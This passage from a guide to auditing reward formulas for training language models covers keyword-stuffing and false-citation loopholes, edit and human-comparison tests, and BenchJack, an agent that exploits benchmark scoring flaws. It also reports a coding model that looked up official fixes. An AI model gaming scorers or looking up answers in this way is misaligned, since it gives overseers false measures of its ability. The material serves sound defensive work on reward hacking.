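
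S′ = g × max(0, 1 − 0.25 × max(0, L − 1)).

In the first version, g is 1 if the reply contains every keyword, has a p of at least 0.3 and is at least half as long as the reference. Otherwise g is 0. Extra cheerfulness no longer raises the score, and length lowers it only beyond the reference length. The second version replaces the minimum length with a judge that reads the customer's email and the reply and decides whether the reply answers the question.

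| Reply | Original formula | With conditions | With conditions and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reply | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful reply, twice as long | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Empty reply | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheerful list of keywords | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The same list, padded to the reference length | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheerful reply with a false delivery date | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |

A reply with a false delivery date can still pass, even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the judge doesn't see the order record. Comparing the promised date with that record would close this remaining loophole. The keyword condition may now do more harm than good, because it fails a helpful reply that says "your new lamp" instead of "replacement".

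The new formula also produces many ties. Every acceptable reply up to the reference length gets 1 and every failure gets 0, so a GRPO group made up entirely of failures gives the policy no learning signal.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the preference-order check into a number. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)),

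where P is the number of pairs that the formula and a person rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the formula, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a person ranks the helpful reply first, the longer one second, and the empty reply and the keyword list joint last. For these four replies, the original formula's coefficient is (2 − 3) / √(5 × 6), or −0.18, and the final version's is a perfect 1. Adding the reply with the false delivery date, which the person would also rank joint last, lowers the final version's coefficient to 0.53. A high coefficient therefore means little if the designer has left out the awkward cases.

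In a study with 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues found that participants chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. The study covered only one small simulated task.

### Conditions and penalties in two published formulas

Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write and repair web pages with a formula of the same shape:

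reward = G × max(0, weighted sum − penalties).

G is a product of pass-or-fail conditions, such as whether the page builds and whether a repair has made another measured quality worse. The maximum with 0 is needed because, without it, a page that met every condition but had a negative sum would score below a page that failed one.

For each metric of the page's appearance, the researchers recorded a way to exploit it and something that offsets the exploit. For example, making all the gaps on a page the same size raises the score for consistent spacing but lowers the score for placing related items close together. They also require the model's starting page to score at most 0.4 if left unchanged.

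That cap is rather high under the risk check. In one of their examples, a successful repair earns 0.83, while a repair that damages something else earns 0. If the untouched page earns the full 0.4 and these are the only two outcomes, attempting a repair raises the average score only when it succeeds more than 48% of the time. A weak model could therefore score higher by leaving the page alone. A lower cap would reduce this loophole.

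Subtracting penalties from a total score is less dependable than requiring conditions to be met. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited a seven-term reward for agents that search for information and cite sources. One term subtracts 0.55 times the share of seven warning flags that an answer raises. Citing a passage the agent never retrieved raises one flag, which lowers the reward by only 0.55 / 7, or 0.079 points. A full grounding score adds 1.05 points, so raising that score by 0.075 is enough to offset the penalty for the false citation.

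Liu and colleagues then replaced citations in recorded answers with citations to passages the agent had not retrieved. In 6.66% of cases, the most favourable replacement scored at least as high as the original. An extra penalty of 1.2 for citing unretrieved passages reduced the figure to zero.

A larger set of penalties that included the same one left it at 3.37%. In one case the false citation lowered the score by 0.386 but also removed a different penalty of 0.8 that the original answer had incurred, for a net gain of 0.414. Before adding a penalty, a designer should therefore check whether making an answer worse could remove the penalty.

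When a quality has no natural threshold for a pass-or-fail condition, a geometric mean can still limit how far strong scores make up for weak ones. It multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. *Step 6*, a set of training slides on country indexes (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), gives a country 10 for food, 8.6 for water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either water or sanitation raises the ordinary average by 5%. The geometric mean rises by about 3.7% with an extra point for water and about 19.7% with an extra point for sanitation. It rewards improving the weakest score most, though strong scores can still partly make up for a weak one.

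### From objectives to weights

Finding faults in a finished formula is easier than writing a good one. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a three-step procedure for doing so.

1. The designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which the formula can measure as the duration of a trip.
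2. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement can be left out if the formula already accounts for all its causes, and an algorithm finds the cheapest sufficient set.
3. A person chooses between pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Each choice rules out some of the possible weights, and the next pair is chosen to cut through the middle of those that remain.

The number of questions in the third step grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of measurements and κ rises with the precision required. The paper's evidence is a proof that the algorithm in the second step works, along with known limits on the number of questions in the third. The paper has no experiment or user study.

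For the shop, the third step could find better weights but would probably miss the keyword list. If the weights are positive, asking a person to compare two outcomes narrows the possible weights only when each outcome is better on some measurement. The list is at least as good as the helpful reply on every measurement, so the person would never be asked to compare them. The person also judges hypothetical outcomes built from the measurements, so there may be no actual text showing that one of them is a list.

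Shi and Knox recommend replacing measurements that a policy could game with a more diverse set, so that gaming all of them at once requires something close to the intended behaviour. The shop's formula already has three quite different measurements, but a single list still games all three.

The second step also conflicts with Knox's earlier advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them, because it lets a designer measure causes instead of the outcome. This is safe only if the diagram includes every cause that matters.

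Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a small set of measurements and write them as code. The method then learns their weights from preferences between imagined outcomes that differ in at most two measurements.

The researchers used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, with two target rewards for each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare how the learned reward and the target ranked 500 simulated runs. On one insulin target, the method scored 0.85 when a language model chose between outcomes, given a realistic written description of the goals. A language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. The method did better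 in most of the comparisons, but it did worse on one traffic target with the realistic description.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used no human participants, so it is unclear whether people could choose sensibly between imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. They also trained no policies on the new rewards and judged them by their rankings of existing runs, so the results can't show whether a policy would find loopholes.

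## Testing a formula with edits, human comparisons and a search for high scores

Calculations on paper can only catch bad outputs that somebody has thought of. Running the scoring program on real outputs catches more, and designers can do most of this before they train anything. Starting with the cheapest tests makes sense because they reveal obvious faults before anyone has paid raters or trained a model.

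| Step | Input | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial policies | Empty, fixed and malformed outputs for every task | The tasks on which they earn points | Minutes of computing |
| Edits | A few hundred ordinary outputs, each with one change | The change in score for each kind of edit | About 2,000 scorings |
| Human comparisons | Pairs of outputs, grouped by score gap | How often people and the formula agree | One or two hours of raters' time for 600 quick judgments |
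| Judges with and without the criterion | About 20 answers to each of ten prompts | Whether answers that meet a criterion are better overall | About 1,200 judge calls per criterion |
| Search for high scores | Up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and an adversary that can read the scoring program | The highest-scoring outputs and any working exploits | Generating the outputs and reading the winners |
| Short trial run | The repaired formula and a held-out measure | Early changes in behaviour | About a sixth of a full training run |

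### Trivial policies

A copy of the prompt, a long list of common short answers and a malformed output are worth scoring, along with an empty output and a single fixed answer. A grading program may crash on a malformed output and record no score, and the final average may then leave that task out.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) include a test of this kind in a 30-question checklist for agent benchmarks. They treat a task's scoring logic as flawed if an agent that returns empty responses scores above zero. This test would have caught the τ-bench refusal tasks that a do-nothing agent could pass.

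Zero is a sensible limit for pass-or-fail checks, but many formulas have no meaningful zero. For those, the untrained model's average score on the same prompt is a better comparison. GRPO reinforces a blank answer that scores 0 on any prompt where real attempts average −0.3.

Trivial policies reveal only the crudest loopholes. They say nothing about bad outputs that look like real attempts.

### Editing one feature at a time

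An edit test makes one change at a time to ordinary outputs. The designer decides in advance whether each change makes an output better, worse or neither, then checks whether the score moves the same way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes such a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in score, out of 100, under three of the rewards the study also used in training.

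| Edit | Ordinary sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase should not change the score, so the last row shows how far the score moves without a good reason. Under the ordinary sum, naming an item without analysing it added 7.3 points. The rubrics had around 30 criteria, so the average criterion was worth a little over 3 points and a bare mention added as much as about two criteria. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, less than a paraphrase raised it. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and mentions one more item scores about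 six points higher.

Grouping the same criteria removed the reward for naming, and ProRubric added a real penalty for recommending a needless test. But deleting the key advice did not lower any of the three rewards much, even though ProRubric was designed to protect such advice. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group of criteria, so they had no points there to lose. Deletions are more informative when they start from good answers that earn those points.

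It is less clear how well an edit test predicts training. The study repeated two of the edits in other domains, using the ordinary sum, and later trained a model in each domain.

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
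| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

Medicine gained most from both edits and lost most in training, as one would expect. The other three domains fit this pattern less well. Science gained least from the edits but still lost more than dialogue, while writing gained 18.9 points from unrequested material and improved in training. The added material also made answers in every domain, especially writing, fail a separate criterion about padding more often. The paper concludes that these incentives account for most of the pattern across domains, which seems too strong. An edit test shows what a formula rewards, but not whether the policy will produce it or how much harm it will do.

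Edits need to be of similar size to be compared fairly. The researchers also tried weaving extra material into an answer instead of appending it. When the woven-in passages were much shorter than the appended ones, the domains appeared to differ by 31 points, but this difference disappeared once the lengths matched.

Edits can also test a single criterion. One variant added to every checklist a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion weighed between a fifth and a half as much as the whole original checklist. Training with it raised appropriateness under the ordinary sum from 26.0 to 34.2. The training judge failed 54.0% of unedited answers on this criterion, 57.1% of answers with their key sentence removed and 81.7% of answers with extra rubric terms added. The criterion evidently worked by discouraging additions, and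 it would do little to keep essential advice in an answer.

Scoring 300 answers and six edits of each takes only 2,100 judge calls, compared with about 154,000 in one of the study's training runs (300 steps with 512 answers each). Somebody should also read a sample of the edits, because a model told to change one thing often changes another. For images, labelled pairs like those used for ArtifactReward serve the same purpose.

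An edit test covers only the changes the designer lists, usually one at a time. It will miss a trick that raises the score only when combined with another.

### Comparing the formula with people

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, labelled pairs of robot clips themselves and compared their choices with those of a scripted teacher, which always prefers the clip with more task reward. The two sets of labels often differed on every task. In one example, with a four-legged robot navigating a maze, the human label reflected which way the robot was heading, but the scripted teacher's label did not.

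The disagreement also affected conclusions about algorithms. On some easy tasks, two earlier kinds of reward model did better with scripted labels than with human ones, so testing with scripted labels alone would have overstated their performance. Kim and colleagues warn that scripted evaluation can be misleading. Most of their sets of human labels took ten minutes or less to collect, and the largest took one to two hours.

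The labels came from the researchers, who knew the tasks well, so other people might have chosen differently. The maze example may also be unreliable. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, left the maze tasks out of their experiments because of what they call a crucial bug in the environment. But the disagreement appeared outside the mazes too.

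A formula did much better in a study of image segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, trained models on comparisons between two candidate segmentations of a small region. Their oracle scored each candidate by its overlap with the correct segmentation, meaning the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Twenty people then judged 30 pairs each, for 600 judgments.

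| Gap between the two scores | Agreement with the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.18 or more | 96.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.18 | 95.3% |
| Below 0.04 | 84.0% |
| All pairs | 92.0% |

The pairs came from the same procedure that supplies them during training, and each of the three bands covers a third of the comparisons that training uses. Hand-picked easy pairs would have given a higher but less informative overall rate. With 200 judgments in each band, the 84.0% could be about five points off in either direction, and the difference between the first two bands could be due to chance. People took 9.4 seconds per judgment, so the whole study took about an hour and a half of their time.

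Jang and colleagues also tested whether mistakes on close pairs do much damage. They reversed the oracle's choice on every pair with a gap below 0.15, which covers at least a third of the comparisons. The model trained on these labels still gained 7.2 points, compared with 10.6 with correct labels. This makes sense if the two candidates in a close pair are about equally good, because choosing the wrong one then matters little.

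A small gap in score doesn't always mean a small gap in quality, though. Under a pass-or-fail check, the single word "config" and a proper explanation of the code both get full marks. Raters should also say how large the difference in quality is, and designers should examine pairs that the formula scores equally but people don't.

An agreement rate also needs a human baseline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked its evaluation judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against physicians' verdicts on whether answers met a set of 34 criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician, compared with other physicians, scored 0.65. The judge therefore agreed with physicians nearly as much as they agreed with each other. The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses, where the judge scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57.

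High-scoring outputs need a separate sample. Agreement can be lower there just because the scores are closer together. In the toy model of quality plus error, the oracle is right on 75% of random pairs but only about 61% of pairs from the top tenth of scores, even though it is equally accurate in both groups at any given score gap. It is therefore more useful to compare high-scoring pairs with ordinary pairs that have the same gap. If agreement is still lower among the high-scoring pairs, the formula is probably rewarding something that people don't value.

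These checks don't cover kinds of output that are missing from the sample. People also judge what they can see in a few seconds, so they would miss a false delivery date in a polite email.

### Judges with and without the criterion

People's choices show that a formula is wrong, but not which criterion is at fault. The method in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) helps with this by having two judges rate the same answers. The researchers start from one criterion, such as "cite primary sources", generate prompts where it might matter, and collect 20 answers to each prompt from several models. One judge sees the criterion and rates from 1 to 10 how well each answer meets it. The other rates overall quality on the same scale without seeing the criterion. Each judge rates every answer three times, and the median is the final score.

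The first check, the Empirical Activation Test, divides the answers to one prompt into those that meet the criterion (a rating above 7) and those that don't (below 7). It then compares their overall quality, as rated by the judge that never saw the criterion:

d = (mean quality if met − mean quality if not met) / pooled standard deviation

If the first group has quality ratings of 8, 7 and 6 and the second has 7, 6 and 5, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so d is 1. The method keeps prompts with a d between 0.5 and 2. A lower d suggests that the criterion makes little difference to quality on that prompt. A higher d may mean that the answers differ in some trivial way, or that too few ratings have made the standard deviation tiny.

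The second check, the Attribution Ratio, looks at one pair of answers:

AR = criterion gap / the larger of the criterion gap and the quality gap

A pair that differs by 2 points on the criterion and 5 on quality scores 0.4. Most of the quality gap probably comes from something other than the criterion, so the method drops pairs that score below 0.6.

Wang and colleagues use the surviving pairs for DPO training. The table compares ways of choosing pairs from the same pool of answers, for an eight-billion-parameter model.

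| How the pairs were chosen | IFBench | PLawBench (legal tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| At random | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Only the judge without the criterion | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Only the judge with the criterion | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Both judges and both checks | 35.00 | 47.89 |

Using both judges worked best on both benchmarks, but each result comes from one training run, and the lead over the best single judge on IFBench is only ten of 300 prompts. The collapse with random legal pairs is less likely to be due to chance.

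An audit can use the first check without building a dataset. If d is near zero for a criterion in a rubric, the formula rewards something that doesn't improve answers to that prompt, and if d is negative, it rewards something that makes them worse. Having two judges each rate 20 answers to each of ten prompts three times takes 1,200 calls. At the price Wang and colleagues estimate for their medical data ($1,600 to $1,900 for 5.38 million calls), that is about 40 cents per criterion, plus the cost of generating the answers.

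The second check can rule out some pairs, but it can't show that the criterion caused the difference in quality. The ratio is 1 whenever the criterion gap is at least as large as the quality gap, even if the better answer is better only because it is clearer. An edit test is stronger evidence because only one thing changes. Both judges were also the same model with different prompts. If that model tends to score long answers highly, it will do so even without the criterion, and any criterion that long answers tend to meet will look valuable. Using a model from a different family as the judge without the criterion would reduce this risk.

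### Looking for the highest scores

The tests so far mostly use ordinary outputs, but training favours unusual ones. An easy way to find some of these is to generate many outputs per prompt with the untrained model and keep the one with the highest score. Raters then compare it with a mid-scoring output for the same prompt, without seeing either score. They also note any faults in the high-scoring outputs, because a fault that appears ten times probably points to a loophole in the formula.

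The toy model gives a rough idea of how much this can reveal. Suppose again that one output in 1,000 contains a loophole that adds at least 10 points to its score without improving its quality. The table shows how often the winner is truly better than the middling output.

| Outputs per prompt | Without the loophole | With the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 68% |

The loophole is obvious with 1,000 outputs for each of 100 prompts, but would be easy to mistake for noise with only 100 outputs per prompt. A search therefore provides little evidence about behaviour much rarer than one output in the number sampled, and training can make very rare behaviour common by reinforcing it step by step.

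An adversary can search for rare loopholes. For a rubric or a text formula, the adversary can be a person or a language model told to write a bad output that outscores a good one. For agents, the adversary also has to attack the program around the formula.

### BenchJack

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the source of the 30-question checklist, introduced such an adversary, BenchJack, in May 2026. BenchJack gives a coding agent a benchmark's source code and takes the agent through three main stages.

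1. In reconnaissance, the agent finds out how the benchmark runs and scores a task, lists all the tasks and marks every point at which the tested agent's output enters the scoring program.
2. In the flaw scan, it looks for eight kinds of flaw and records where each one is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-analysis tools help with this.
3. In exploit construction, it builds an attack that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks, runs it and improves it.

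The attack must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test, so editing the benchmark beforehand doesn't count.

The eight kinds of flaw are

- a shared environment for the agent and the scoring program
- answers within the agent's reach
- a scoring program that runs the agent's output as code
- a judge that an answer can instruct
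- loose string matching
- gaps in the scoring logic
- trust in results that the agent could have altered
- permissions that the task doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. It reported 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. Nine of the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The tenth, on AgentBench, succeeded on all the database tasks but stayed below 90% overall because the benchmark's other tasks are so varied.

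The exploits are firmer evidence than the number of flaws, since an exploit has to run and earn its score, while some of the 219 flaws can't be exploited alone. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can ruin the score, while many that each affect one task may hardly change it. Shared environments and trust in results that could be altered did the most damage, and rewriting the scoring formula would fix neither.

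BenchJack can read the scoring code, which a model in training usually can't, so a working exploit doesn't prove that the model will find it. Some models do find exploits without help. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes.

After a second coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploits almost always failed, so rerunning them alone would have made nearly all the patches look successful. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

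After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena and OSWorld, and none in the last two, though it may have missed some exploits. Wang and colleagues chose these four benchmarks because the first patches had worked, so the figures don't show what repairs achieve on a typical benchmark. They think only a redesign will help where the agent and the scoring program share a process.

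### Deciding whether to train

Any of the following should block training until someone has repaired the formula or the program around it:

- a trivial policy matches the untrained model's average score on more than a few prompts
- an edit that clearly makes outputs worse raises the score by more than a paraphrase does, or deleting something essential from a good output doesn't lower it
- raters don't clearly prefer the highest-scoring outputs to middling ones
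- the adversary has a working exploit that the policy could also carry out.

These limits are a matter of judgement, and a project where mistakes are dangerous should set stricter ones. Disagreement on close pairs is acceptable if raters also find the two outputs about equally good. A criterion with a d near zero needs rewording or removal. After a repair, the designers should rerun every test with a new attack and score some outputs they know are good, because a stricter check can easily reject those.

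Before training starts, the team should write down its held-out measure, the sample it will use and the drop in that measure at which it will stop. The measure should not depend on a judge from the same model family as the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges scored the same medical answers on the physicians' criteria. Training with the ordinary sum lowered scores by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but by only 8.2 when the judge came from the training judge's family.

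The same study shows why the limits should be written down. Its researchers had specified that ProRubric should beat the ordinary sum by at least 10 points under a weak penalty for drift and by at least 5 under a stronger one. The margins were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second fell short. Without the written limit, a 4.3-point margin could easily have been counted as a success.

A short trial run then shows how training on the formula changes the policy. Besides the held-out measure, the team should track output length, variety and how often each known loophole appears. If the formula is a rubric, the team can also measure the self-internalization gap with little extra effort. People should also read a new sample of high-scoring outputs, since the ones they read before training came from a different policy.

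Fifty training steps can be enough to expose a bad formula, but a trial that short can miss most of the damage from a formula that acts more slowly. The researchers retrained their medical models and tested them every 50 steps. Under the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test and to 23.8 after 300 steps. Under ProRubric, it fell to 50.3 by the first test and to 35.3 by the end. A 50-step trial would therefore have shown more than 60% of the ordinary sum's eventual loss but only about a quarter of ProRubric's, so ProRubric would have looked almost harmless.

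Other behaviours start even later. In the CHERRL runs with planted biases, exploitation began as late as step 478, and one model trained with a uniform length penalty was still fairly accurate at step 400 but later collapsed. A trial much shorter than the full run can't rule out late changes like these, so the team has to keep testing throughout training and save the model at each test. If the held-out measure falls, they can go back to an earlier version. Picking the highest-scoring of many saved versions tends to select one that the measure overrates, so the final choice needs a new set of human comparisons.
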